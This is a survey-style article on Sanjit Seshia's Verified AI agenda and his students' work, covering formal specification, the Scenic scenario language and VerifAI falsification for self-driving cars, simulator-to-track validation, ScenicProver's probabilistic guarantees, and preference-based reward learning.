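# Sanjit Seshia's students and influence on verified AI research

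## Seshia's place in formal methods and the Verified AI agenda

Sanjit Seshia is a professor of electrical engineering and computer sciences at the University of California, Berkeley. Seshia works on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying, checking and constructing computer systems. Chip designers use them routinely, and programmers use them to find bugs and security holes. In 2016 Seshia and two co-authors asked what it would take to apply the same techniques to systems that contain machine learning. They called the goal Verified AI, meaning AI-based systems with strong, ideally provable, assurance that they meet a mathematical specification. Doctoral students and postdocs did much of the work that followed, building tools for testing self-driving cars in simulation, for learning goals from people, and for monitoring a system while it runs.

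### A braking car, with and without a neural network

In slides from 2021, Seshia divided formal methods into specification (what a system must or must not do), verification (why it does or does not meet the specification) and synthesis (how to build it so that it meets the specification).

Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and has a perfect distance sensor. Its controller brakes fully once an obstacle is 12 metres away. The car and its controller are the system, S. The environment, E, contains stationary obstacles that come into view more than 12 metres ahead. The specification, Φ, is that the distance d to any obstacle never drops below 2 metres, or "always d ≥ 2" in temporal logic, a logic for statements about time.

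S satisfies Φ in every environment that E allows. The car's stopping distance is v²/2b = 100/10 = 10 metres, so it stops with 2 metres to spare, wherever the obstacle stood at first. This calculation covers infinitely many cases, which no number of test drives could do. If E also includes a pedestrian who steps out 8 metres ahead, S no longer satisfies Φ in every environment, and a verification tool would return that pedestrian as a counterexample.

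If a camera and a neural network that recognises pedestrians replace the perfect sensor, S, E and Φ all become hard to write down. S now contains a component with perhaps 60 million learned parameters, whose rules nobody wrote. E has to cover everything that changes the picture, such as rain, glare, clothing and other drivers. A colour image of 1000 by 600 pixels can take 256 to the power of 1.8 million values, most of which are noise that no street would produce. For Φ, a specification of the network itself would need a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which nobody has.

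### The agenda of 2016

Seshia wrote the agenda with Dorsa Sadigh, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, and the Berkeley professor S. Shankar Sastry. It began in July 2016 as a white paper for a Carnegie Mellon workshop on safety and control for AI. The three revised it as *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and expanded it for Communications of the ACM in 2022. The agenda names five challenges and pairs each with a principle.

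Environment modelling comes first. People who verify device drivers usually take the cautious approach of letting the environment do anything within stated limits. In city traffic, this makes the tool report many spurious bugs, because other drivers could always cause a crash. The proposed principle, introspection, is to analyse S to find assumptions A about the environment that guarantee Φ and that the car can check with its own sensors as it drives. For the braking car, A would be that nothing appears closer than 12 metres. The weakest sufficient A is best because it covers the most situations, but it may be too hard to monitor or to explain to a human driver, in which case designers have to use a stronger one. Seshia and colleagues also wanted engineers to gather data actively, for instance from people in driving simulators, so that models of human drivers are based on observation.

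On formal specification, they wrote that "when the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem!" They proposed that engineers specify the end-to-end behaviour of the whole car instead of trying to define a pedestrian. A requirement to keep a minimum distance is easy to state and doesn't mention the neural network. Engineers can work backwards from it to the network's inputs and find the errors that matter. A missed pedestrian may be harmless at 200 metres but not at 12. To test the network alone, engineers can use a "likely specification", which a program infers from examples of behaviour (specification mining). The agenda also calls for specifications that yield a number as well as a yes or no, because machine-learning objectives are expressed as costs and rewards.

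Learning systems are hard to model because they are large and because they may keep changing after their designers have checked them. The principle for this challenge is abstraction, which means replacing the network with a simpler model that a verification tool can handle and that still represents the uncertainty. One candidate is the convex Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step chance events in which each learned probability may lie anywhere within a range. Explanations of the network's outputs would make the abstraction easier.

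Computational engines are the solvers and search procedures that carry out verification. Exact verification of a system that mixes software with physical motion is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can answer every case. Seshia and colleagues therefore recast verification as optimisation. For the braking car, the margin ρ is the smallest value of d(t) − 2 over a whole drive, which is positive if the car kept its distance and negative if it broke the specification. A search program can then vary the scenario to try to make ρ negative. This directed search for violations is called falsification, and finding none proves nothing about safety. The agenda also proposes randomised generation of test and training data. In a technique called control improvisation, a generator must satisfy a hard constraint (every example is legal), a soft constraint (examples resemble real ones) and a randomness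 requirement (the examples are spread out enough).

The last challenge is correct-by-construction design, which the three thought was perhaps the toughest. They proposed formal inductive synthesis, in which a learner generates a candidate, an "oracle" such as a falsifier returns a counterexample, and the learner generates a new candidate. They doubted that this would be enough for something like autonomous driving, so their principle also calls for checking during operation, with a simple, verified module as a backup for the complex one.

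The 2022 version splits the five principles into fifteen, three for each challenge, and cites two open-source tools the group had built in the meantime: Scenic, a language for describing driving scenarios, and VerifAI, a toolkit that searches them for failures. It also acknowledges that much work remained. For example, provably safe, end-to-end deep reinforcement learning did not exist.

"Verification" has a broad meaning throughout. It includes best-effort searches for failures using simulation and a formal specification, and most of the group's practical results are searches of this kind rather than proofs.

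System-level specification spares engineers from having to define a pedestrian, but a result about the whole car holds only relative to the environment model E. If the simulated pedestrians look unlike real ones on camera, the result is little evidence of how the car will behave on the street. A good part of the difficulty therefore moves from the specification into the environment model. This is probably worthwhile for a car, since simulators improve and a definition of "pedestrian" in pixels may never come.

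### Prizes for solvers, invitations for AI

Seshia was well known in formal methods before working on verified AI. Seshia's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University was on UCLID, a verification tool. PLDI's *Sanjit Seshia*, a conference profile, credits that work with helping to pioneer satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), the automatic solving of logical formulas that also contain arithmetic, arrays and the like.

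Suppose, for example, that a program must find numbers with (x < 3 or x > 10), x = y + 5 and y > 0. In one common design, a fast solver for pure true-or-false logic chooses which of the four statements to make true. It might first choose x < 3 along with the two statements about y. An arithmetic routine then finds that these conflict, because x must be above 5 if y > 0. The logic solver rules out that combination and tries x > 10 instead, and the arithmetic routine finds x = 11, y = 6. Many verification tools now use a solver of this kind.

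Seshia was one of 21 people who shared the 2021 CAV Award for "pioneering contributions to the foundations of the theory and practice" of SMT. The award is given by the conference on Computer-Aided Verification, one of the main meetings of the field. The other recipients include Clark Barrett, Nikolaj Bjørner, Leonardo de Moura and Cesare Tinelli, as well as Randal Bryant and Shuvendu Lahiri, who built UCLID with Seshia. According to the award committee, several groups came up with the idea independently in 2002.

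IEEE, the engineers' professional association, made Seshia a Fellow in 2018 "for contributions to formal methods for inductive synthesis and algorithmic verification", according to the bibliography page *Sanjit A. Seshia*. The 2020 International Conference on Software Engineering gave a Most Influential Paper award to a 2010 paper that Seshia co-wrote, according to a conference profile, *Sanjit Seshia*. That paper predates the Verified AI agenda by six years. IEEE CEDA's *Sanjit A. Seshia* also lists a mid-career award for cyber-physical systems (systems in which software senses and acts on the physical world), a teaching prize and a fellowship of the Association for Computing Machinery.

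NSF's *Sanjit Seshia* describes the research honoured by his 2007 Presidential Early Career Award as "at the nexus of verification, learning theory, and control systems". So Seshia's work already combined verification with learning nine years before the Verified AI agenda, although the award was for embedded systems.

None of these citations mentions Verified AI, partly because CAV considers only contributions at least five years old. But work on verifying AI has already won a top prize in the field. The 2024 CAV award went to Barrett, David Dill, Kyle Julian, Guy Katz and Mykel Kochenderfer for Reluplex, an algorithm that applies verification to deep neural networks. Reluplex proves properties of a network in isolation, a component-level approach that Seshia's agenda had set aside in favour of verifying whole systems.

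Seshia's work on AI has earned him invitations to speak. He gave keynotes on Verified AI at the Runtime Verification conference in October 2019 and the NASA Formal Methods conference in May 2020, and returned to the NASA conference in 2023 with "Design Automation for Verified AI-Based Autonomy". The most recent evidence of an invitation is *Sanjit Seshia*, a biography posted without a talk title by the organisers of Netys, a June 2026 conference on networked systems. Programme committees choose keynote speakers partly to hear about new directions, so three keynotes in four years show that formal-methods researchers wanted to hear about the agenda, but not that anyone adopted it.

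Seshia's best-documented conference role was at CAV 2012, which met in Berkeley. An index of proceedings, *Sanjit A. Seshia*, lists Seshia as an editor of that year's volume, a job that customarily goes to the programme chairs.

### Two papers that took the ideas further

In *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2020) called on the formal-methods field to turn to AI. Jeannette Wing is a formal-methods researcher who was then at Columbia University and had once run the computing directorate of the US National Science Foundation. The paper starts from the standard question of formal methods, whether a model M satisfies a property P in an environment E, written E, M ⊨ P. For a self-driving car, M is the whole car and the neural network is one part of it. For the difficulty of specifying such a system, Wing refers readers to a 2018 paper by Seshia's group, whose nine authors include Ankush Desai, Tommaso Dreossi,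 Daniel Fremont, Shromona Ghosh, Edward Kim and Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte, all students or postdocs. The 2021 magazine version of *Trustworthy AI* also describes VerifAI as "state-of-the-art".

Wing draws to a limited extent on work by Seshia's group. Wing cites the group's papers on specification and robustness but not the 2016 agenda itself, and the formula with E was in common use long before Seshia used it.

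Wing then takes up topics the agenda hardly covered. She adds fairness, privacy, accountability and transparency to the list of properties, and warns that some of these may never have a formal definition. Wing also wants to verify the learned model on its own, and restates the question as D, M ⊨ P, where D includes both available and unseen data. Nobody expects a model to work on every possible distribution of data, so someone has to specify which distributions a proof should cover. The assumptions about unseen data may also repeat those that went into the model, which would make the check circular. Wing suggests either testing D separately with statistical tools or starting with a description of D small enough to inspect by hand and then refining it. Seshia's group has a version of the same problem, since an environment model needs its own justification.

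Four years later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) made a much more ambitious proposal. It argued that developers of highly capable AI should have to supply quantitative safety guarantees, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Seshia is a core author, alongside Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and Wing is a contributing author. The proposal has three parts: a world model that predicts what the AI's outputs would do, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that certifies the AI against both. These correspond to E, Φ and the yes-or-no question in the braking-car example.

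Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly draw several parts of their approach from Seshia's agenda, and they list its 2022 version among seven central examples of the approach. They adopt its advice to specify the whole system when a component is hard to specify, and its method for splitting a proof among components when some have no specification of their own. Their self-driving car example uses Scenic as one way to write the world model, and includes runtime monitors and a backup system.

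"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", which Seshia co-authored, mostly adds scale and grading. The guarantee may be a probability instead of a proof, and society should help to set the acceptable risk. The paper grades world models from level 0 (none) to level 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. A level 4 verifier is an automated tool that feeds a system test inputs and picks the next ones based on its responses, which fairly describes the Berkeley tools' falsification in a simulator. The paper sets level 8 as the minimum for strong guarantees. By that standard, much of what the Verified AI agenda has delivered in practice falls short of a guarantee.

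To the objection that the world is too complicated to model well enough, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof over n steps still holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this bound is about 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. That seems right, but the AI's model could be accurate and still be impossible for humans to audit, and the proposal depends on humans being able to audit it. They reply, more convincingly, that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least writes them down.

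The two papers provide different kinds of evidence of Seshia's reach. Wing wrote independently and drew on the group's work for particular points, whereas Seshia co-wrote the 2024 paper, which describes its proposal as a convergence of several existing programmes. The acknowledgements trace it to the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety, where Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple discovered how similar their agendas were. Seshia's agenda was one source of the proposal, and the one that had been applied most to real vehicles.

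### The doctorates of 2026

A good deal of the group's work has little to do with Verified AI. The bibliography page *Sanjit A. Seshia* lists at least 301 papers between 1999 and 2024, and the doctorates of 2026 cover a similarly wide range of topics. Ameesh Shah's work, on training agents by reinforcement learning under constraints written in temporal logic, is closest to the agenda. Adwait Godbole works on hardware security; SemPat, his 2024 paper with Seshia, looks for patterns an attacker could use to extract secrets from the inner workings of a processor. Justin Wong's SimpleStrat, also from 2024, is AI research that involves hardly any verification; it gets language models to give more varied answers. Shaokai Lin's PretVM is a virtual machine for concurrent programs that have to meet deadlines. Other Berkeley professors also co-wrote Lin's and Wong's papers, so Seshia's co-authorship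 doesn't show who their main adviser was.

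## Scenic and scenario-based testing: Fremont, Kim, Dreossi and Ghosh

A self-driving system would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to show statistically that it is as safe as a human driver, according to an estimate in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* by Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026). Engineers therefore also use scenario-based testing, which tests cars on particular types of situation, such as a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing. They run most of these tests in a simulator. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) traces this approach to PEGASUS, a German research project on automated driving, and the car industry has its own standard for writing scenarios, OpenSCENARIO. Seshia's group at Berkeley contributed Scenic, a language in which a scenario is a probability distribution, so one short program can produce any number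 of different test cases.

### How a Scenic program works

Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2018), in *Scenic*, introduced the language in a paper for the 2019 meeting of PLDI, a conference on programming languages. Suppose a tester wants pictures of a car 10 to 20 metres ahead, slightly turned but fully in its lane. In the notation of that paper, the program is roughly:

```
ego = Car
other = Car offset by (-10, 10) @ (10, 20),
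        facing (-5, 5) deg relative to roadDirection
require other is in lane
```

The first line creates the car that carries the camera. The next two put another car up to 10 metres to either side of it and 10 to 20 metres ahead, turned by up to 5 degrees from the direction of the road. A pair of numbers in brackets means that every value in the range is equally likely. The last line is a requirement that every scene has to meet. A small library supplies the map, including the lane.

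To make a scene, Scenic draws the random values, for example 6.2 metres to the right, 14 metres ahead and 3 degrees of turn. That car would be outside the lane, so Scenic discards the whole draw and tries again. It also discards draws in which objects overlap, leave the map or are out of the camera's view, although the program doesn't state these rules. The advantage of this technique, called rejection sampling, is that the accepted scenes have exactly the distribution that the program defines.

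If one draw in 20 meets the requirements, a scene takes 20 draws on average. Each draw is quick because it needs only some geometry and no simulation, but the number of draws rises steeply with the number of conditions. Three independent conditions that each hold in one draw in 20 all hold in one draw in 8,000, and if the requirements contradict each other, the program never stops. Fremont and colleagues reduce the number of draws by pruning. For instance, a car 1.8 metres wide can't have its centre within 0.9 metres of the road's edge, so Scenic can rule out that strip before it draws anything. Pruning cut the number of draws by a factor of three or more in some cases, and every reasonable scenario they tried took at most several hundred draws, or a few seconds.

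Testers can also write a soft requirement, which must hold with at least a given probability. This makes Scenic closely related to control improvisation, which is part of the agenda.

The 2018 language described still scenes. A longer paper, *Scenic* (2020), extends the language to moving scenes and adds ways to combine small scenarios into larger ones. A behaviour is a short program attached to a car or a person. For example, a driver might follow a lane at a random speed between 7 and 10 metres per second, with an interrupt that brakes whenever anything comes within a random safety distance. Scenic passes each scene to a simulator, which draws it and computes the physics. The simulator may be a video game, a driving simulator such as CARLA or a flight simulator.

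### Searching for failures with VerifAI

Most scenes from a typical program are harmless. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents the VerifAI toolkit, which searches repeatedly for the harmful ones. A sampler picks values for the scenario's features, such as positions, colours and speeds. The simulator runs the scenario and records every object's position at each moment. A monitor scores the record against a specification in temporal logic, and the sampler uses the score to choose the next values.

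The score is the margin ρ from the braking-car example. With a required gap of 5 metres, a run whose smallest gap was 3.2 metres scores −1.8 and fails, while a run whose smallest gap was 5.4 metres scores 0.4 and narrowly passes. Values similar to those in the second run are worth sampling next because it came close to failing. A pass/fail result would not distinguish that run from one with 40 metres to spare.

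VerifAI offers several samplers. The cross-entropy sampler shifts its random draws towards values that have scored badly so far, and the Bayesian optimisation sampler uses past scores to predict which untried values are promising. Others ignore the scores, which gives more varied tests.

In one of the case studies, a simulated car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down car, using a neural network to estimate its distance from the cones. VerifAI varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the moving car. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the moving car changed lanes too late and crashed. The specification covered the whole system, as the agenda advises, and required only that the car keep its distance from the cones and not overshoot. The network had no specification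 of its own, but the search still found a precise fault in it.

### Retraining a car detector

Fremont and colleagues also used Scenic to improve squeezeDet, a neural network that draws boxes around cars in images. They first trained it on 5,000 pictures from an existing set of screenshots, taken at intervals while the AI in the video game Grand Theft Auto V drove around. The network's precision, the share of its boxes that match a real car, was lowest when one car partly hid another.

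They then wrote a short Scenic program to generate pictures of partly hidden cars, replaced 250 of the 5,000 training pictures (5 per cent) with these, and retrained the network. They repeated this eight times with different random selections. Average precision on pictures of overlapping cars rose from 62.8 to 68.9 per cent, while precision on ordinary pictures barely changed, from 72.9 to 73.1 per cent. Recall, the share of real cars that the network finds, rose from 65.7 to 67.3 per cent on pictures of overlapping cars and stayed at 37 per cent on ordinary pictures.

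Another experiment started from a picture of one car that a network had labelled as three. Fremont and colleagues varied one feature at a time and traced the mistake to the car's model, its angle and its closeness to the camera. When they replaced a tenth of the training set with pictures of close cars, precision on a general test set rose from 82.9 to 87.4 per cent, while recall fell by about one point. Using cropped, flipped and blurred copies of the original picture instead, a standard remedy, lowered precision to 78.7 per cent.

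It seems that a small number of well-chosen pictures can repair a known weakness without enlarging the training set. The gain on overlapping cars is modest, given that the baseline varied by about 6 points. The test pictures came from the same video game as the training pictures, so the experiments don't show that the network got better at detecting cars on real streets.

### From the simulator to the track

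One objection to testing in simulation is that a failure may be the simulator's fault. Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested this objection in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), working with the American Automobile Association's branch for Northern California, Nevada and Utah, and with LG Electronics, whose simulator they used. They built a detailed virtual copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California, and ran the same scenario in both places. In the scenario, a car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on.

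The Scenic program varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. The score was the smallest distance between the centres of the car and the pedestrian, minus 2.5 metres. VerifAI ran 1,294 simulated tests, of which 2 per cent had a negative score. The team chose seven of these tests for the track: two that had failed, three that had passed but lay close to failures, and two that had passed comfortably. They did 23 runs of these tests with a real Lincoln MKZ, the open-source driving software Apollo and a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

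| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Same result on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5 per cent) |
| Safe, including the marginal tests | 15 | 14 (93.3 per cent) |

One of the five unsafe runs ended with the car hitting the dummy. If the simulation results were unrelated to the track results and the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a hundred. The choice of tests also matters in practice, because eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half-day for about 25 runs. The same number of tests drawn at random from a scenario in which 2 per cent fail would produce about half a failure on average.

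The objection still holds in part. Three of the eight runs expected to be unsafe from the simulations were safe with the real car. More worryingly, in one test the simulated car kept 5.85 metres away but the real car came within 1.94 metres. Across repeated runs of a single test, the smallest distance ranged from about 3 to 14 metres. Fremont and colleagues concluded that their simulator was good enough to find tests worth running but not to support guarantees about the real car. They also used only one scenario, one car and an old version of Apollo. On this evidence, a simulated failure is worth following up but still needs to be confirmed, and a simulated pass deserves less trust than the 93.3 per cent figure suggests, because missed failures are the more serious error.

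The recordings did help explain what went wrong. Before the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, including the one the simulator had missed, Apollo kept switching between giving way and overtaking. In the fifth, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

### The four researchers

Daniel Fremont has stayed closest to this work. He earned a doctorate in Logic and the Methodology of Science at Berkeley, had a post at UC Santa Cruz by March 2020, and is now an associate professor there. His group continues to develop and apply Scenic.

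Edward Kim was a doctoral student whom Seshia advised jointly with Alberto Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, another Berkeley professor. Fremont, by then a former student of the group, sat on the committee for Kim's thesis, *Simulation-Based Testing, Validation, and Training with Probabilistic Programming* (2023). The thesis describes two ways to check a simulated failure, the track tests and a search of real recordings for scenes that match a Scenic program. It also applies Scenic to training people in virtual and augmented reality.

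Tommaso Dreossi, a postdoc, and Shromona Ghosh, a doctoral student, shared first authorship of the VerifAI paper with Fremont. Ghosh stayed in autonomous driving, joining the robotaxi company Waymo. Dreossi worked on search at Amazon, then moved to the biotech company insitro, and has left the field.

### Adding proofs to the tests

Falsification can find failures but can't measure how likely they are. Estimating that likelihood requires independent random runs and some statistics. If all n runs pass, then with confidence c the true chance of passing is at least (1 − c)^(1/n). A thousand clean runs give a bound of about 99.3 per cent at 99.9 per cent confidence. But the tester has to start again after every change to the car and can't use what is already known about its parts.

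*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) offers a way around this. Eric Vin is a doctoral student of Fremont's, and Seshia is a co-author. Engineers split the system into components and give each one a contract stating what it guarantees and under which assumptions. They can support a contract with simulated tests, a proof in Lean (a language in which a computer checks every step), or a plain assumption, such as a manufacturer's specification. ScenicProver combines the results into one probability and lists the evidence behind it. If one contract holds with probability at least 0.96 and another with at least 0.99, both hold with probability at least 0.96 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.95.

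Their main example is an emergency braking system that uses the median reading from three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera, has no guarantee. Vin and colleagues proved in Lean that when the radar and the laser are both accurate, the median must lie within their error bounds, whatever the camera's reading. The proof covered 35 per cent of the situations in their Scenic program, so they could spend all the simulation time on the other 65 per cent.

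After eight hours of simulation, ScenicProver showed that the car keeps its distance with probability at least 94.59 per cent. Testing the car as a whole for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55 per cent, which ScenicProver exceeded within 15 minutes. For a drone flying along a wall in wind, the lower bounds were 99.81 per cent with ScenicProver and 99.61 per cent with whole-system testing, so ScenicProver cut the upper bound on the drone's failure rate by about half.

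These gains are useful, but they depend on assumed sensor guarantees and brake strength. The sensors were simplified models, and the result applies only to the simulated car, so the gap that the track tests measured remains. A bound of 94.59 per cent is also far too low to put a car on the road, although the true figure may be higher.

The proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. Vin and colleagues spent considerable time writing the Lean proofs for the car by hand. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone, which was about as complex, in a few minutes. Lean checks the proofs either way, so the user doesn't have to trust whoever wrote them.

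### What counts as good driving

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Berkeley and Iowa State University, formally defines 19 driving objectives, from avoiding collisions to passenger comfort, and ranks them in groups. Violating a rule adds a penalty of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. In a rulebook of four rules, a collision might add 8 and passing too close on the right 1, so a drive with both faults scores 9. Breaking one rule therefore always adds more than breaking all the rules below it combined. The ranking agreed with human judgements about which of two drives was better in 80.9 per cent of comparisons. That is close to the practical limit, as individual annotators typically agreed with the majority only about 84 per cent of the time.

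The benchmark, written in Scenic, has 200 common scenarios and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports filed in California. Chang and colleagues ran VerifAI on two simple driving agents, one that follows a planned path by fixed rules and one that had learned to drive by trial and error. In the near-accidents, between 93 and 99 per cent of runs broke at least one rule. Even a jerky stop can count as breaking a rule, so the weighted scores are more informative. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the agent with fixed rules averaged 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the learned one 0.25.

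### Who else uses Scenic

Groups with no Berkeley author have also built on Scenic. In *VAST*, Ito and Azumi (2026) of Saitama University in Japan connected it to Autoware, open-source driving software that also runs on real vehicles. They chose Scenic because they considered it the most suitable mature language with built-in probabilities. Connecting the two took considerable work because they use different map formats. Dangerous encounters occurred in 10 of 25 runs when other cars were placed at random on the approach to a blind junction, and in 20 of 25 when the program kept the cars near the junction and timed their release. Both versions used Scenic, so the difference shows the value of a well-written scenario more than any advantage over other languages.

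Other groups want to spare testers from writing Scenic. In *Chat2Scenic* (2026), Gao, Miao and colleagues from the Technical University of Munich and University College London used language models to turn 123 descriptions, many of them from vehicle regulations, into Scenic programs piece by piece. About 76 per cent of the programs compiled, compared with 30 and 16 per cent for two earlier methods. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compares language models of different sizes on a similar task.

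At Macquarie University in Sydney, Safa and colleagues used a model to turn American crash reports, including the sketches, into Scenic programs. Asking the model for Scenic code directly often gave errors, so they had it fill in a simpler structured form, which they call Extended Scenic, and used templates to convert the form into Scenic. The model got at least 97 per cent of the details right in every category. The resulting tests of Autoware reproduced the traffic violations in the reports across 2,000 variations.

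All of this is university research, so it shows that Scenic is a common tool among academics who test driving software, but not that carmakers have adopted it.

In *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction*, Rong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), of the University of Toronto and the self-driving company Waabi, object that languages such as Scenic are laborious to write and maintain. They also want to avoid rejection sampling. In their system, a language model turns a description into constraints, and an SMT solver, the kind of tool that Seshia helped to pioneer, computes positions and speeds that satisfy all of them. For the car 10 to 20 metres ahead, the solver would work out where the lane is and put the car there, without generating and rejecting samples. It can also solve the constraints again during the run, as the car under test reacts. *Declarative Scenario-based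 Testing with RoadLogic* also uses a solver, with scenarios written in OpenSCENARIO's language.

The argument for solvers is strongest when a test needs several exact coincidences, such as two cars reaching a junction at the same instant, because random sampling almost never produces them. Rong and colleagues did better than their main rival on 80 scenario descriptions, but that rival was a learned model, not Scenic, so they didn't measure the advantage over rejection sampling. In Ito and Azumi's tests, sampling took less than 0.1 seconds even with 16 other road users, and running and restarting the simulator took nearly all of the time, so a faster sampler would have saved them very little time. A solver also returns some scene that fits, not a fair draw from a distribution, and ScenicProver's probabilities depend on fair draws. Solvers therefore look better for staging one precise event,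 and rejection sampling for estimating how often a car fails.

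## Learning goals and specifications from people: Sadigh and Vazquez-Chanlatte

VerifAI can test a car only against a specification that someone has written. "Stay 5 metres from pedestrians" is easy to write, but few passengers could say how much speed they would give up for a smoother ride, and someone instructing a robot may forget a rule that seems too obvious to mention. Two of Seshia's doctoral students worked on learning the goal from people instead. Dorsa Sadigh, a co-author of the 2016 agenda, showed people pairs of drives, asked them to choose one from each pair, and used their choices to learn a reward function, a formula that scores how good a drive is. Marcell Vazquez-Chanlatte used demonstrations of a task to infer a specification, which every attempt either satisfies or breaks.

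### Choosing between two drives

The standard way to learn a reward function is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the rewards that would explain how someone does a task. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues pointed out that people often can't demonstrate what they want. Few people can steer all the joints of a robot arm at once, and drivers can show how they drive but not how they would like to be driven. People also struggle to score a manoeuvre, but find it much easier to say which of two is better.

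Sadigh's doctoral thesis gives the details. The reward of a drive A is R(A) = w · f(A), where f(A) is a list of features, such as speed and closeness to other cars, added up over the drive, and w is the list of weights to learn. At first the program treats all weight vectors of length up to 1 as equally likely. It then shows the person two drives, A and B, which start from the same situation and in which the other car behaves identically. If d = f(A) − f(B) and the person chooses A, the update is

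```
new p(w)  ∝  old p(w) × 1 / (1 + exp(−w · d))
```

If the person chooses B, the sign of w · d flips. The formula allows for mistakes, so an answer makes some weights less likely but never rules them out.

Suppose the only features are speed and clearance, and A is slower than B but keeps further away from other cars, so that d = (−1, 2). For a person who cares mostly about speed, with weights (0.8, 0.2), w · d is −0.4 and the chance of choosing A is 40 per cent. For a cautious person, with weights (0.2, 0.8), w · d is 1.4 and the chance is 80 per cent. If both kinds of person were equally likely beforehand, someone who answers "A" is twice as likely to be cautious as to care mostly about speed.

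The program also chooses which pair of drives to ask about. For each possible pair, it estimates how much probability each answer would remove from the space of weights, then picks the pair whose smaller amount is largest. Under the formula above, this is the pair whose answer the program can predict least reliably. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, proved that with about three times as many questions (ln 20 ≈ 3.0), this one-step-at-a-time strategy removes at least 95 per cent of what the best possible strategy would remove. The proof does not account for errors from sampling or imperfect optimisation.

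An answer can be hard to predict because the weights are uncertain, or because the two drives are so alike that the person can't choose between them. Two identical drives have a predicted split of 50–50, so they make an ideal question by this measure, even though the answer would be useless. Sadigh's implementation used a simplified update, min(1, exp(w · d)), under which an identical pair removes nothing. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), from Sadigh's later group at Stanford, addressed the problem more directly by choosing questions by how much information their answers are expected to yield, which also favours questions that people can answer.

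Sadigh tested the method on a simulated road with two cars and five features: staying on the road, staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. A simulated user with hidden "true" weights answered the questions. Sadigh measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones, on a scale where 0 is the starting point and 1 is a perfect match. The method did significantly better than a version that didn't optimise its questions (t(1999) = 122.4) and one that chose from a fixed set of questions (t(1999) = 35.4), with p < 0.0001 in both cases. The t-values show that the differences were consistent but don't measure their size. After 200 questions, the learned weights were close to the true ones. Designing questions from scratch was no better than using a fixed set when the drives didn't have to be physically possible for a car.

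Real people then answered ten questions each and rated the resulting drives on a seven-point scale. They preferred drives based on their learned weights to drives based on altered weights. But most of them ended up with very similar weights, so the study didn't show that the method could personalise a car. Sadigh blamed the limited features and the simulator. The small number of questions may also have contributed, because everyone started from the same reference distribution and ten either-or answers provide at most ten bits of information.

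Sadigh's Stanford group, ILIAD, later worked on this inefficiency. Its *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) extended the method to batches of questions. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) brought demonstrations back in, because even a clumsy demonstration contains far more information than a comparison. Anca Dragan, a co-author of the 2017 paper, has also continued this research. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Dragan and Stuart Russell, treats actively designed questions as an established technique.

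Developers of language models also train reward functions on people's choices between two answers, often with the same formula. That formula, known in statistics as the Bradley–Terry model, dates from 1952, so the resemblance is not evidence that Sadigh influenced language models.

### Testing a car against an imperfect model of the driver

A self-driving car can use a learned reward function to predict what a human driver will do, but the prediction may be wrong. Sadigh's thesis treats this as a falsification problem. Suppose the driver's true reward for any drive differs from the learned one by less than δ. The driver might then take any action whose learned reward is within 2δ of the best, since the true reward could be δ higher for that action and δ lower for all the others. A program can search these actions for the one that is worst for the self-driving car.

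At a simulated junction, the two cars crossed safely when the human driver followed the learned model exactly. The safety requirement failed once δ reached 0.025, and the cars collided at 0.05. In another scenario the threshold was 0.11. Sadigh estimated a realistic δ by asking people to compare more drives, which gives a bound that holds with a chosen level of confidence. The result is therefore a test and not a guarantee, but it shows how wrong the model of the driver can be before the car becomes dangerous.

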